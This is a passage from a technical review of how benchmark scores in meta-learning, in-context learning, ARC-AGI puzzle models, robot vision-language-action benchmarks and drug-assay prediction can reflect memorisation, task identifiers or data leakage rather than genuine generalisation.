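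Most of the gain that Rajendran and colleagues found with MAML on miniImageNet came from shuffling the class numbers within fixed groups of five classes. Drawing new groups as well, the standard procedure, raised accuracy from 42.7% to 46.0%. They also tested two methods that are unaffected by numbering because they classify a picture by comparing it with the support examples. One of these, matching networks, got 33.8% with or without shuffling, and 39.8% with new groups. Regrouping therefore helps separately from shuffling, by giving the model more varied tasks.

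Angles do not have interchangeable labels. For the pose problem, Rajendran and colleagues instead added the same random offset to every answer in a task's support and query sets, a technique they call meta-augmentation. The image no longer determines the answer, and the model has to work out the offset from the support set. If the offset ε is independent of the data and can be recovered from the original and shifted answers, then

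H(Y′ | X) = H(Y | X) + H(ε),

where H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty, and Y′ is the shifted answer. Four equally likely offsets add two bits of uncertainty, which only the support set can remove. Ordinary data augmentation, such as cropping or rotating a photograph of a dog and keeping the label "dog", adds none and leaves the memorised solution intact.

The offsets lowered MAML's pose error from 3.74 to 2.34 without weight decay, but only from 5.39 to 4.99 with it. Too much variation made the results worse again. MAML did best with two possible offsets, and a version with random weights did best with four.

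This remedy works only if the tasks still make sense after the change. Predicting an angle does, because an angle measured from a different starting point is still an angle. Yin and colleagues give the counterexample of a system that suggests medicines, where each patient is a task and the patient's earlier responses are the support set. Assigning medicines to symptoms at random would leave no medical problem to learn from.

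### Limiting what the model can store

For such cases, Yin and colleagues restrict the weights. A network that memorises has to store the solutions to all the training tasks, while one that adapts can get part of the solution from each support set. Their method treats each restricted weight as a draw from a normal distribution with a learned mean and variance. The training loss includes a penalty of β times the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far these distributions are from a standard normal one. Storing a precise fact about a training object requires precise weights, which raises the penalty. The method does not restrict the weights that process or adapt to the support set, so using it adds no penalty. In the sine experiment, the weights attached to the one-hot cue shrank almost to zero.

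The strength β needs tuning. If it is too small, the network memorises, and if it is too large, the network cannot store what the tasks have in common.

Yin and colleagues also tried a penalty on activations, the numbers that the network computes for each query. The query input passes through a noisy intermediate layer, and the penalty limits how much information about the input gets through. This can fail because the network may compute the memorised answer before that layer and pass on only the answer. An angle takes few bits to express, so the penalty stays small and the network still ignores the support set. A penalty on the weights prevents this, because computing the answer from the image alone requires a lot of stored information. In the pose experiment, the activation penalty worked at only some of the learning rates tested, while the weight penalty worked at all of them.

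The weight penalty also has a theoretical justification. With n training tasks, K query examples in each and a loss between 0 and 1, the expected loss on new tasks exceeds the training loss by at most

(√(1/(2(K − 1))) + √(1/(2(n − 1)))) × √(KL + ln(n(K + 1)/δ))

with probability at least 1 − δ, where KL is the divergence in the penalty. The proof assumes that training tasks and new tasks are independent draws from one distribution. For 50 objects with 15 query images each and δ = 0.05, the allowance is 0.90 even when KL is zero. That is almost the whole range of the loss, so the formula gives a reason to expect that the penalty helps but guarantees very little in an experiment of this size.

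Other remedies change the adaptation itself. When MAML memorises, its adapted weights are nearly the same for every task. Pan, Rajak and Shrivastava (2021), in *Meta-Regularization by Enforcing Mutual-Exclusiveness*, rewarded differences between tasks' adapted weights and reported an accuracy gain of about 36% on Omniglot with fixed class numbers. Gogoi, Tiwari and Verma (2024), in *Perturbing the Gradient for Alleviating Meta Overfitting*, added random noise to the gradient steps. They also proposed a feedback step that retrains the starting weights using the loss on a test task. The task is then no longer held out, though the step may be useful to someone who cares only about that task.

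### Recognising a task from its examples

A model can use the support set and still recall a known solution, if it uses the examples only to identify the task. Research on this mostly concerns in-context learning, in which a model picks up a task from examples in its input without any change to its weights. These studies usually use a transformer, the type of network behind most language models.

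Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, trained transformers on problems of the form y = wᵀx + noise. Each task was a list w of eight numbers. The transformer saw up to 16 pairs of x and y, and predicted y for the next x. Training used many examples but only M different tasks, w₁ to w_M. Two formulas mark the extremes of what a model could do. The first recalls:

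ŵ = Σ pᵢwᵢ, with pᵢ proportional to exp(−Σⱼ(yⱼ − wᵢᵀxⱼ)²/(2σ²)).

The recall formula averages the training tasks, giving more weight to those that fit the examples. No predictor has a lower expected error on the training tasks. The second formula is ridge regression, ŵ = (XᵀX + σ²I)⁻¹Xᵀy, where the rows of X are the example inputs and σ² is the variance of the noise. It does not use the training tasks, and it is the best predictor for new tasks drawn from the full normal distribution. Suppose each task were a single slope, the training slopes were 1 and 3, and the new slope was 5. As the number of examples grew, the ridge regression estimate would approach 5, but the recall formula's estimate would never exceed 3.

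The check before adaptation cannot detect this kind of recall, because the prediction does depend on the support set. Raventós and colleagues detected it by comparing the transformer's predictions with both formulas. With up to about 64 training tasks, the transformer matched the recall formula and did badly on new tasks. With more tasks, it moved towards ridge regression. More examples per task moved the model towards recall just below a threshold of between 16,384 and 32,768 tasks, but closer to ridge regression above it, even though recall would have given a lower training error. The threshold was between 2,048 and 4,096 tasks for a smaller transformer, and roughly doubled each time the number of entries in w doubled.

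The range of training tasks matters as well as their number. Goddard, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?*, used tasks that are directions in ten-dimensional space, and trained models only on directions within a chosen angle of a fixed one. For angles up to about 120°, the models did well on new tasks inside the training region and worse on those outside it. For larger angles, they did equally well in every direction. When Goddard and colleagues varied both the angle and the number of tasks, they found three outcomes: failure on all new tasks, success only inside the training region, and success everywhere. The second outcome corresponds to generalising to new tasks from known families, and the third to generalising to new tasks from new families. These two outcomes look the same on a benchmark whose test tasks all come from the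 training region.

In ten dimensions, a training angle of 120° covers about 94% of all directions. With noisier data the transition came at about 135°, which covers about 99%. Partial success outside the training region began at 45°, which covers less than 1%. These models generalised to some extent from narrow training, but uniform accuracy required tasks from nearly the whole space.

*You Don't Need Feature Learning to Do In-Context Learning* (Turnbull and Simon, 2026) found that the distribution of the training tasks matters even when their number stays fixed. The paper studied kernel regression, which predicts from a fixed measure of similarity between inputs, on the problem used by Raventós and colleagues. As training data increased, the model learned the average training task first, then something close to ridge regression, and finally the recall formula. Error on new tasks fell and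 then rose. Recall depends on fine statistical detail in the set of training tasks, and when Turnbull and Simon removed that detail, transformers began to memorise much later.

Researchers disagree about whether a model keeps a general method once it has learned one or eventually replaces it with recall of the training tasks. Cagnetta and Christensen (2026), in *In-Context Learning Before Specialisation*, analysed artificial documents on D topics, each with its own frequencies for K words. With N documents of T words each, an ideal learner that specialises in the training topics has an excess error of about DK/(2NT). Doubling the number of topics therefore doubles the data needed before recall takes over, but does not change the data needed to learn the general method. In this theory, a sufficiently flexible model always ends with recall. Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026), in *Distinct mechanisms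 underlying in-context learning in transformers*, trained transformers to predict sequences from random processes and found two thresholds in the number of training processes. Below the first, the model memorised the processes without learning the best general method. Between the two, it learned that method but later lost it to recall. Above the second, it kept the general method, which they suggest is because the network cannot store so many processes. The two results are compatible if the limit is the network's capacity. A larger network trained on the same tasks might then return to recall. Raventós and colleagues found a higher threshold when they enlarged their small transformer, but not when they widened their larger one.

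### From synthetic tasks to large models

Synthetic tasks let a researcher change one thing at a time and calculate what perfect recall and perfect learning would look like. Experiments with them show that a model can have low training error while ignoring the support set, that shuffling labels can prevent this, and that too few or too similar training tasks can favour recall. They do not show how many tasks would be enough for a language model. Raventós and colleagues point out that it is unclear how to divide a large body of text into tasks or measure its diversity. A web page may contain several tasks or none, and two requests that look different may need the same skill.

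Even when tasks are mutually exclusive, a network can still depend on the training set-up in other ways. *Recombination without composition leads to systematic limits of meta-learned neural networks* (2026) describes networks that learn invented words and rules whose meanings change from task to task and are defined only by the support set. After training with 15 support examples, a network answered 88% of new queries correctly with 25 examples, but only 41% with 40. Extra examples should help a system that has learned to learn, but here they probably hurt because the input no longer resembled the training input.

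Evidence from models closer to practical use is more reassuring about one form of memorisation. *Probing Memorization of Tabular In-Context Learning* (2026) tested models that predict a column of a table from example rows. When training repeated the same pairings of support and query rows, some of the ten tables showed detectable traces of memorisation. When the rows were paired at random each time, as is normal in practice, only one table did. That trace was weak, with a detection score of 0.575 (0.5 is chance), and appeared only after ten passes through the data, when two to five are usual.

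Large language models have trained on far more varied material than any of these systems, which should favour general learning, but they also have far more room to store particular tasks. In *Can In-context Learning Really Generalize to Out-of-distribution Tasks?*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2024) found that models could learn arbitrary new labels from a prompt only when the test data otherwise resembled the training data. They warn against the common use of this ability as evidence that a model has learned a new task, because the model may have been attaching new names to a task it already knew.

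## Tests that change the task identifier, the instruction or the scene

A model's score can depend more on whether it is told which task it faces than on how well it has learned. Researchers noticed this early in continual learning, where a network learns tasks one after another and should not forget the earlier ones. In *Three scenarios for continual learning*, van de Ven and Tolias (2019) trained networks on handwritten digits in five tasks, first telling 0 from 1, then 2 from 3, and so on. In the easiest scenario, the network is told which pair a digit comes from and only has to choose between those two. In a harder one, it is not given the pair and only has to classify the digit as the first or second of its pair. In the hardest, it has to pick the right digit out of all ten. Elastic weight consolidation, a well-known method that protects the weights that mattered for earlier tasks, scored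 98.6% when the network was given the pair and 20.0% when it had to choose among all ten digits.

Guessing would give 50% with two choices and 10% with ten, so part of the gap comes from the number of choices. But 20% is also the score of a network that recognises only the last two digits it learned. The network could still distinguish a 0 from a 1 if it was given that pair as the options, but it could not identify the pair from the picture. The score of 98.6% is therefore far too high unless the system will always be given the pair.

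Researchers have since applied the same idea to trained systems by changing one part of the input and leaving the rest alone. Some changes should alter what the model does. If someone asks a robot for the tomato sauce instead of the soup and it still reaches for the soup, it must be taking its task from something other than the instruction. Other changes, such as repainting the wall, should make no difference. Passing this second kind of test is weaker evidence, because a robot that replays one fixed movement would pass too. A test of robustness therefore needs to be paired with one in which the right behaviour changes. Recording what the model does when it fails also helps, since a low score can mean either confused behaviour or a perfect performance of the old task.

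### Puzzle identifiers

ARC-AGI-1 is a collection of puzzles made of small coloured grids. Each puzzle has a few pairs of input and output grids that follow one rule (the support set), and the solver has to produce the output for a new input (the query). In June 2025 the Singapore company Sapient presented the Hierarchical Reasoning Model (HRM), a network with only 27 million parameters, and claimed a score of 41% on the 400 public evaluation puzzles. In its paper, Sapient attributed this score to a brain-inspired design with a slow planning part and a fast working part.

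ARC Prize, which runs the benchmark, then analysed the system, and its *The Hidden Drivers of HRM's Performance on ARC-AGI* gives a different explanation. HRM never receives a puzzle's demonstration pairs as context for a query. Its training program splits each puzzle into single pairs of grids and labels each pair with a puzzle_id, which combines a code for the puzzle with a code for any rotation, flip or colour swap. The network looks up the puzzle_id in a table that holds one embedding, a list of numbers adjusted during training, for each puzzle_id. It then predicts the output grid from the input grid and the embedding alone. The network can therefore learn a puzzle's rule only by training on that puzzle's demonstration pairs. To answer a query, it solves many rotated and recoloured versions, then the program reverses the changes and picks the answer by majority vote.

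A network of this kind has no embedding for a puzzle outside its training data, so HRM's training data included the demonstration pairs of the 400 evaluation puzzles, along with 400 training puzzles and 160 from a related collection. ARC Prize ran the whole procedure on 100 hidden puzzles and got 32%, nine points lower than on the public puzzles. It also had to train the network on the hidden puzzles' demonstration pairs, so the run did not test a finished network on unfamiliar material. Nobody had matched the public and hidden puzzles for difficulty, and ARC Prize considered the drop to be on the high side of normal variation. With 400 and 100 puzzles, the standard error of the difference is about five points, so chance could also explain much of the drop. A system badly overfitted to the public puzzles might have fallen to 10% or less.

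ARC Prize then removed the other 560 puzzles and trained HRM only on the demonstration pairs of the evaluation puzzles. HRM still scored 31%, about three quarters of its original score. Some of that 31% may come from what the evaluation puzzles have in common. An earlier system by Liao and Gu, which trains on one puzzle at a time, scored 21%. ARC Prize guessed that HRM would score about the same under that restriction but did not have time to check. The brain-inspired design mattered less than the training procedure, since an ordinary transformer of the same size came within about five points of HRM.

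In ARC Prize's view, HRM performs test-time training, in which a system adjusts its weights to each new task before answering. ARC Prize does not consider this data leakage, because training never used the answers to the evaluation queries. That seems right, since every new puzzle comes with demonstration pairs that a user would also have. But the 41% score supports only the claim that this procedure can learn a puzzle by training on its examples. A reader would normally take a score on an evaluation set to mean that a network learned to solve puzzles from one set and then applied the skill to another, and this score does not show that. *How to Train Your HRM* likewise treats training on the evaluation tasks as necessary, because each has an entirely new rule, and finds that the early gains from pre-training may not persist.

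In *Tiny Recursive Models on ARC-AGI-1* (2025), Roye-Azar, Vargas-Naranjo and colleagues tested the identifier directly in the Tiny Recursive Model (TRM), a smaller, 7-million-parameter successor. They changed only the identifiers in a trained copy that ARC Prize had published, keeping the grids, the weights and the voting over 1,000 versions the same.

| Identifier | Puzzles solved |
| --- | --- |
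| Correct | 40% |
| One blank identifier for every puzzle | 0% |
| A random wrong identifier for each puzzle | 0% |

A score of zero follows from the design, because only the task identifier specifies which rule the network should apply. The result does rule out the possibility that the network was recognising puzzles from the look of the input grid. If it had been, it should have solved at least some of them with a blank identifier.

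Roye-Azar and colleagues say that the result does not imply label leakage, because the evaluation identifiers do not overlap with the training identifiers. Taken literally, the claim about identifiers cannot be right. McGovern (2025), in *Test-time Adaptation of Tiny Recursive Models*, repeated TRM's training on the harder ARC-AGI-2 with the original mix of data, which included the evaluation puzzles' demonstration pairs but not their query pairs. Each puzzle, and each altered version of it, has its own embedding, and the embedding of a new identifier starts untrained. If the evaluation identifiers had been absent from training, even the correct ones would have had untrained embeddings, and a score of 40% would make no sense. The claim is true only if it means that the evaluation puzzles differ from the puzzles in the training set. There was probably still no label leakage, for the reason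 that ARC Prize gave in the case of HRM.

Roye-Azar and colleagues suggest that each embedding may work as a key to a stored program that the rest of the network runs. If so, a network already trained on many puzzles should be able to learn a new one by finding a suitable embedding. McGovern tested this by training only the new embeddings on the new puzzles' demonstration pairs, and the score was close to zero. Training all the weights worked much better, and in the 2025 competition this approach solved 6.67% of the hidden ARC-AGI-2 puzzles. At least part of a puzzle's solution therefore seems to be in the shared weights. But the embeddings-only test was fairly short and started from a network trained on the easier ARC-AGI-1, so longer training or a better starting network might have given a different result.

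### A robot benchmark with almost the same tasks in training and testing

Many robots now run on vision-language-action models, which take camera images and a written instruction and produce movements. Developers usually start with a model that can already interpret images and text, then train it on robot demonstrations. The most common benchmark for these models is LIBERO, a simulation of a single robot arm. It has 40 tasks in four groups (Spatial, Object, Goal and Long), and each task usually has 50 test runs. By 2025 several models succeeded in more than 95% of runs.

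Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *LIBERO-PRO*, describe a task as

T = (l, e, G), with e = (W, O, R₀).

Here l is the instruction and G is the condition for success. The environment e consists of the visual surroundings W, the objects O and their starting positions R₀. In LIBERO, a test task T′ typically has

l′ = l, W′ = W, O′ = O and G′ = G,

and only R₀ changes, by amounts too small to notice by eye. A high score therefore supports only the weakest of the claims that a benchmark can make, that the model handles new examples of a known task. It also leaves open how the robot knows what to do. If a scene always comes with the same instruction, the robot can take its task from the scene and ignore the words.

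LIBERO-PRO varies four things: the colour, texture or size of the objects; their positions; the surroundings; and the instruction. The new instruction may reword the old one or set a different task, so LIBERO-PRO sometimes lists five types of change. Zhou and colleagues required every changed task to remain physically possible, and tested the models OpenVLA, Pi0 and Pi0.5.

Success rates above 90% fell to zero in some settings, mostly when the objects had moved or the task was new. In the Goal group, OpenVLA and Pi0 never succeeded with the objects in new positions, while Pi0.5 succeeded 38% of the time. When Zhou and colleagues moved the objects gradually, the success rates of OpenVLA and Pi0 collapsed after 0.2 units and that of Pi0.5 after about 0.4. The three models' scores on LIBERO had been much closer together.

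The robot's movements are more informative than its success rates. In one task, it had to put a bottle of salad dressing in a basket. With alphabet soup in place of the dressing, it picked up the soup. With the dressing gone, it grasped at the empty spot. With the instruction replaced by "xxx", it picked up the dressing as usual. The robot carried out the trained task regardless of the instruction and the objects in front of it, whereas one that was merely confused by strange input would probably have wandered or stopped.

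### How separate datasets tie a camera view to a task

Larger training sets do not necessarily prevent this. Open X-Embodiment, a collection of more than a million robot demonstrations, combines the work of many laboratories, each with its own room, cameras and list of tasks. In *Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies*, Xing, Luo and colleagues (2025) counted about 182,000 different task instructions in the collection, of which only 165 overlapped between sub-datasets. A model can therefore infer from the background or camera angle which laboratory a scene comes from, and so which tasks are likely. When instructed to put a spoon on a towel, a task from one sub-dataset, three models trained on the collection all went to pick up a can of coke, a task found only in another.

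Xing and colleagues also worked out how strong this link is in a simple case. Let u be the features that matter for the task, such as the instruction, and v those that should not, such as the camera position. Two sub-datasets of equal size have no values of u or v in common, and within each of them u and v are independent. The normalised mutual information between u and v, which is 0 if they are unrelated and 1 if each determines the other, is then

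4 / (C + 4), where C = H(u₁) + H(u₂) + H(v₁) + H(v₂).

H is entropy in bits, so C measures the variety inside the two sub-datasets. With one task and one camera position in each, C is 0 and the result is 1, so the camera position fully reveals the task. With four equally common tasks and four equally common positions in each, C is 8 and the result falls to a third. But the camera position still reveals which sub-dataset the scene belongs to, which is always one bit. More variety makes this bit less useful but doesn't remove it. Removing it requires overlap, with the same tasks filmed from the same positions in both sub-datasets.

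Xing and colleagues built pairs of sub-datasets in LIBERO, each with its own set of object positions and range of camera angles. They trained three models on the pairs, then tested them with the camera ranges swapped. When each sub-dataset had little variety and the two camera ranges were far apart, the models relied entirely on the camera angle and never succeeded. Success rates rose above zero when the researchers widened each range or brought the two closer together. The models stopped following the camera angle before they learned to do the right task, so a model can improve while its success rate is still zero.

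Some kinds of variety made generalisation worse. When Xing and colleagues increased the number of camera angles from two to ten but gave each task its own angle, one model's success rate on exchanged combinations dropped to zero, because each angle had become a clue to the task.

The same thing happened with a real robot arm and the model Pi0. In training, one instruction always went with camera A and another with camera B. When the robot received camera B's instruction while using camera A, it often did camera A's task. The shortcut score in the table is a human rating of how strongly the robot tended to do this.

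| Training data for Pi0 | Shortcut score | Success on new combinations |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Two instructions, each with its own camera | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| The same, plus a third object filmed by both cameras | 0 | 0.75 |
| The same two instructions, plus artificial images from the other camera's position | 0.15 | 0.55 |

The third object worked best, but it also brought new demonstrations, which may have helped in other ways. The artificial images are a cleaner test of the explanation because they came from a program that redraws a scene from another angle. They added no new movements, and most of the shortcut still disappeared. They are also useful to anyone who cannot film more. In a further experiment, Xing and colleagues exchanged objects between images from different scenes. This reduced the shortcut too, but they did not measure whether the robot completed its tasks in that experiment.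 They have not shown that any of these repairs would work on the whole of Open X-Embodiment.

### Blank, translated and replaced instructions

*LIBERO-Plus* (Fei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested ten models under seven kinds of change: object layout, camera, the arm's starting position, instruction wording, lighting, background and image noise. Models with almost the same score on LIBERO performed very differently under these changes.

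| Model | LIBERO | Camera moved | Arm starts elsewhere | Instruction reworded | Background changed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 97.1% | 59.7% | 37.2% | 81.5% | 92.4% |
| UniVLA | 95.2% | 4.3% | 50.3% | 71.8% | 80.0% |
| Pi0 | 94.2% | 15.8% | 6.6% | 61.0% | 78.5% |

Some of the differences have ordinary explanations. For example, OpenVLA-OFT uses a second camera on the robot's wrist, and a version without the wrist camera fell to 16.8% when the main camera moved.

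Rewording the instructions lowered success rates less on average than most of the other changes, which could mean that the models understand language well or that they hardly use it. Fei and colleagues therefore gave OpenVLA-OFT no instruction, and its success rate in the Object group barely changed. They also changed the instructions to name a different object in the same scene, asking for tomato sauce instead of alphabet soup. Success rates fell almost to zero, and the robots tended to fetch the original object. So the models tolerated rewording largely because they ignored the instructions.

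*When Does Language Matter?* (Dong, Han and colleagues, 2026) translated LIBERO's instructions into nine other languages and tested OpenVLA-OFT and Pi0.5, both of which succeeded about 97% of the time in English. The average success rate fell to between 51% and 65%, depending on the model and language. It fell to between 6% and 17% on the Goal group of tasks, but stayed between 65% and 98% on the Object and Long groups.

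LIBERO's design explains most of this pattern. All ten tasks in the Goal group use the same scene, so the robot can't tell from the image which one to do. A robot that chose one of the ten at random and performed it perfectly would succeed 10% of the time, about the same as the models. In the Object group, the scenes differ from task to task, so a robot can often work out what to do without understanding the instruction. With instructions in French, OpenVLA-OFT scored 97.6% in the Object group and 15.2% in the Goal group. An average over the four groups therefore mixes tests in which the instruction is essential with tests in which it is nearly redundant.

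The two studies partly disagree. With a blank instruction, Fei and colleagues found a large loss only in the Long group, which held up fairly well under translation. A model may react differently to a blank than to a sentence in Thai. The multilingual result fits the design of the Goal group better, since all ten goals share the same scene and no model can guess the right one from it.

### Scores in late 2026

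LIBERO itself can no longer separate the best models. Liang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *CogACT2*, report 99.4% on LIBERO and 94.6% on LIBERO-Plus for a fairly small model. Robustness to changes of camera, light and wording has thus improved much since the first tests. On LIBERO-PRO the same model gets 63.2%, the best result in their comparison. *HABILIS Brain 0* (2026) reports LIBERO-PRO results by type of change for another model trained on ordinary LIBERO. That model gets 93.0% with reworded instructions, 71.9% with altered objects, 18.1% with new positions and 21.5% with new tasks.

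*Training Reasoning Models in Simulation to Natively Use Real Robots* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a very different approach. The model is a general language model that can interpret images. It reasons in words before every movement, and it learned LIBERO by trial and error instead of copying demonstrations. Tang and colleagues compared its results with those published for Pi0.5.

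| Model | LIBERO | LIBERO-PRO, average of four changes | Objects in swapped positions | New task in a familiar scene |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pi0.5 | 96.9% | 53.3% | 20.8% | 0.75% |
| Reasoning model of Tang and colleagues | 74.4% | 62.1% | 57.5% | 57.4% |

Pi0.5's average of 53.3% isn't representative of any of its individual results. For the average to be that high, its scores on the other two changes, new wording and a new look for the objects, must average about 96%. So the model almost always succeeds when the movement it learned is still the right one, but rarely when the task changes. CogACT2 and the reasoning model are 25 points apart on LIBERO but one point apart on LIBERO-PRO. A buyer can't tell from the averages alone which of the two would follow a new instruction.

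Pi0.5 kept less than one hundredth of its LIBERO score on new tasks in familiar scenes, while the reasoning model kept about three quarters. Tang and colleagues suggest that the difference may come from reasoning about a task instead of imitating demonstrations. The comparison can't establish this, because the two models also differ in size, earlier training and how they control the arm. A separate result supports the claim that the reasoning model learned something general. It succeeded in 39.0% of runs in LIBERO's Long group after training on the other three groups, compared with 0.4% before any robot training.

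A high score under reworded instructions does not by itself show that a model follows them. In *VLA-Δ*, Lu, Li and colleagues (2026) report 89.0% under LIBERO-Plus's language changes, compared with 82.6% for Pi0.5, and take this as a sign that their model is less sensitive to superficial differences in wording. They may be right, but a model that ignored its instructions completely would also be unaffected by rewording. Only a test with a new goal in the same scene can distinguish between the two explanations.

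Scores from different papers are also hard to compare. For Pi0.5 on LIBERO-PRO, Liang and colleagues report 58.6%, while Tang and colleagues report 53.3%. Both papers use four types of change, and Liang and colleagues exclude changes of environment, which they found unstable. Because the same model's score can differ by five points between papers, a lead of two or three points means little when the scores come from different papers.

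### Whether the changed tests are fair

A developer could object that these tests require something the model never learned to do. Some changes may even make the task impossible, because a moved camera no longer shows the object or the arm cannot reach a new position. Failing such a test is not evidence of a shortcut. The best answer to this objection is another system that succeeds on the same tests. The reasoning model's 57.4% on new tasks in familiar scenes shows that many of those tasks are possible, and that Pi0.5's 0.75% is not simply due to the benchmark. Before this result, readers had only the designers' assurance that the changed tasks were feasible.

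Even a feasible test may be unfair if it contains things that are new to the model, because any learner may fail with an unfamiliar object, whether or not it uses a shortcut. The experiments with two cameras avoid this problem, because the robot had trained with each camera and each instruction, and only the combination was new. Replacing soup with sauce from the same scene comes close to this standard. Liang and colleagues apply a similar principle in a new benchmark, RoboTwin-Instr, which changes the instruction but keeps the starting scene fixed. CogACT2 averaged 61.2% on this benchmark. It always chose the right action when the instruction's verb changed, but succeeded in only 10.8% of the tests that changed the order for stacking objects. The best of the nine models reached 14.2% on stacking order, which may be hard for reasons unrelated to language.

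It is also risky to rank kinds of change by how much they lower a model's score, because some are more difficult than others. *RoboSeed* (2026) reports that a model fell from 96.75% on LIBERO to 80.03% on LIBERO-Plus without extra training, and warns that the categories of change differ in difficulty and composition. If a model loses 60 points when the camera moves and 15 when the wording changes, the larger loss may only reflect how far the camera moved, rather than a greater dependence on the camera. Gradual changes, such as the growing distances in LIBERO-PRO, are more informative because they show where a model begins to fail.

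Nonsense instructions have no correct response to compare the robot's behaviour with. Nobody taught the robot to refuse, and fetching the salad dressing may be a reasonable guess from a garbled message. The same applies to Arabic or Thai instructions if the robot's maker promised only English. These tests help show what the robot uses to identify its task, but a low score doesn't mean the robot failed to do what its maker promised. In the multilingual test, the same two models received instructions in the same nine languages for every group of tasks, so unfamiliar language alone cannot explain why success stayed high on the Object group and dropped on the Goal group.

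How much this matters depends on the robot's job. A LIBERO score of 97% may fairly describe an arm that repeats one task under a fixed camera and needs no new instructions. In a kitchen, where people move the bowls and ask for different things, the 0.75% is the more accurate figure. Even a good result on LIBERO-PRO would not be conclusive, because its tasks come from the same families as LIBERO's. For this reason, *HABILIS Brain 0* treats LIBERO-PRO as a test of robustness and draws no conclusions from it about other robots or environments.

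## Comparisons of leaked and clean data

Changing a trained model's input can show that it relies on a leak, but not how many points the leak added to its score. Measuring that increase requires two results that differ only in the leak. A researcher can train the same model with and without the leaked data, or compare one model's score on test items it has seen with its score on items it hasn't. But removing leaked data often changes the amount of training data too, and the seen items may be easier or harder than the unseen ones.

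### One cut-off date for all the assays

Kearnes and colleagues compared leaky and clean training on the 22 Vertex drug assays. They first split each assay by its own dates, training on the oldest 70% of its measurements, using the next 10% to choose among saved versions of the network, and testing on the newest 20%. One assay's training data can then overlap in time with another's test period, so the network may train on a compound's 2013 result in one solubility assay and then be tested on its 2013 result in another.

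A single cut-off date for all assays would prevent this leakage, but the assays covered different periods, so some would have had very little training or test data. Kearnes and colleagues therefore trained a separate clean network for each assay and applied that assay's dates to the other 21. The assay under test kept the same training and test compounds as in the leaky version, and only the data from the other assays changed.

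They scored the networks by AUC, the probability that a network ranks a randomly chosen active compound above a randomly chosen inactive one. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5. They made the comparison for ten networks, which combined five layer arrangements with two ways of weighting the assays. Four of the ten networks show the pattern.

| Network | Median AUC, separate cut-offs | Median AUC, common cut-off | Median change per assay |
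| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Two layers (2,000 and 1,000 units), small assays weighted up | 0.821 | 0.782 | −0.011 |
| Four layers, no weighting | 0.809 | 0.784 | −0.005 |
| One layer of 1,000 units, small assays weighted up | 0.793 | 0.793 | 0.000 |
| One layer of 4,000 units, no weighting | 0.768 | 0.789 | +0.001 |

The medians suggest that the leak improved performance by up to 0.04, but a median over 22 assays can jump when a few assays near the middle change rank. The last column is more reliable because it compares each assay with itself. The largest change in that column for any of the ten networks was 0.011, and none was statistically significant.

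The significance test only counted how many assays rose and fell. For a significant result, at least 16 of the 22 had to move in the same direction. The reported interval for the network in the first row corresponds to 14 falls and 8 rises. The test would usually have missed a leak that slightly helped two thirds of the assays.

Kearnes and colleagues limit the result to their own data, since another collection may have different dates, more closely related assays or different amounts of data. The comparison may also understate the leak's effect, because some clean networks may have had more training data than the leaky ones. If a supporting assay ended before the common cut-off, all of its measurements go into training, including those that the leaky split had kept for testing.

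Splitting each assay's data at random instead of by date had a far larger effect. It raised the first network's median from 0.821 to 0.936, and the median for random forests, a standard method, from 0.719 to 0.916. The random forests learned each assay separately, so none of their increase can have come from other assays. Random splits put close relatives of the test compounds into the training data and also left slightly more data for training.

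### Molecules that appear in several assays

Dates are often missing from public drug data, so later studies mostly look at shared molecules. *Splitting chemical structure data sets for federated privacy-preserving machine learning* explains that splitting each assay separately gives every assay a test set of the right size, but the same compound can then be in training for one assay and in the test set for another. The score then indicates how well a model fills gaps in a table of compounds and assays, rather than how well it predicts results for new kinds of compound. The alternative is to keep all of a compound's measurements on one side of the split, which some algorithms can do for many assays at once. *Analysis of the benefits of imputation models over traditional QSAR models* used both kinds of split, and compared multi-task with single-task models on the split by compound.

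A company that has already tested a compound in some assays can legitimately use those results to predict the missing ones, but a comparison of methods is unfair if only one of them benefits from leaked data. *Large-Scale Modeling of Sparse Protein Kinase Activity Data* examined a multi-task method called pQSAR, whose original procedure included the test set when training one of its components. pQSAR beat random forests trained on one protein at a time when the test data was included, but did worse than them when it was excluded, so the apparent benefit of this form of multi-task learning depended on the leak.

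Overlap can also vary widely within one benchmark. *When Does Context Help?* (2026) trained on the public database ChEMBL and tested on ten proteins from DUD-E, a collection of active molecules and decoys that are presumed inactive. The share of actives already in the training data ranged from 1.2% to 99.1%, with a mean of 50%, while for decoys it was 0.08%. A model could therefore score better by treating familiar molecules as active. The paper argues that this does not affect its main result, a gain of 5.7 points from giving the model the correct context for the target protein instead of a generic one, because both versions were trained on the same molecules. This comparison cancels the leak only if the leak helps both versions equally, and the correct context might also make it easier for the model to recall what it had learned about a familiar molecule.

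A large overlap does not always produce a large effect. In *MolReJev*, Lu, Li and Bian (2026) trained a language model to predict a molecule's label from the four most similar labelled molecules in the same assay. They tested it on 157 held-out assays, and 77.4% of the test molecules also appeared in the training records of other assays. For 7,306 of the 11,676 test molecules, one of those other assays had a similar written description, and the molecule's label there matched its test label 65% of the time. A model that copied these labels and guessed the rest would be right about 59% of the time on balanced assays, according to the formula for copying labels between tasks.

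Thirty of the held-out assays had enough molecules of both kinds for a comparison by AUC.

| Model | Molecules absent from training | Molecules seen in other assays |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Before molecular training, four examples | 0.627 | 0.602 |
| After molecular training, four examples | 0.739 | 0.727 |
| After molecular training, no examples | 0.544 | 0.540 |

The model scored slightly lower on the seen molecules, but it had also found them harder before its molecular training. The gain from training, a fairer measure, was 0.112 for the absent molecules and 0.125 for the seen ones, so exposure may have added about 0.01. Lu and colleagues warn that the two groups also differ in their compounds and labels.

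In the antibody data, 15 variants of a target protein were held out for testing, but 73% of the test antibodies had appeared in training with another variant. The labels for the two variants agreed 99.6% of the time, so a model that copied the training labels would have scored almost perfectly on those antibodies. Without examples, the trained model scored 0.624 on them and 0.540 on antibodies it had never seen. It had trained on the data only once and had evidently memorised little of it.

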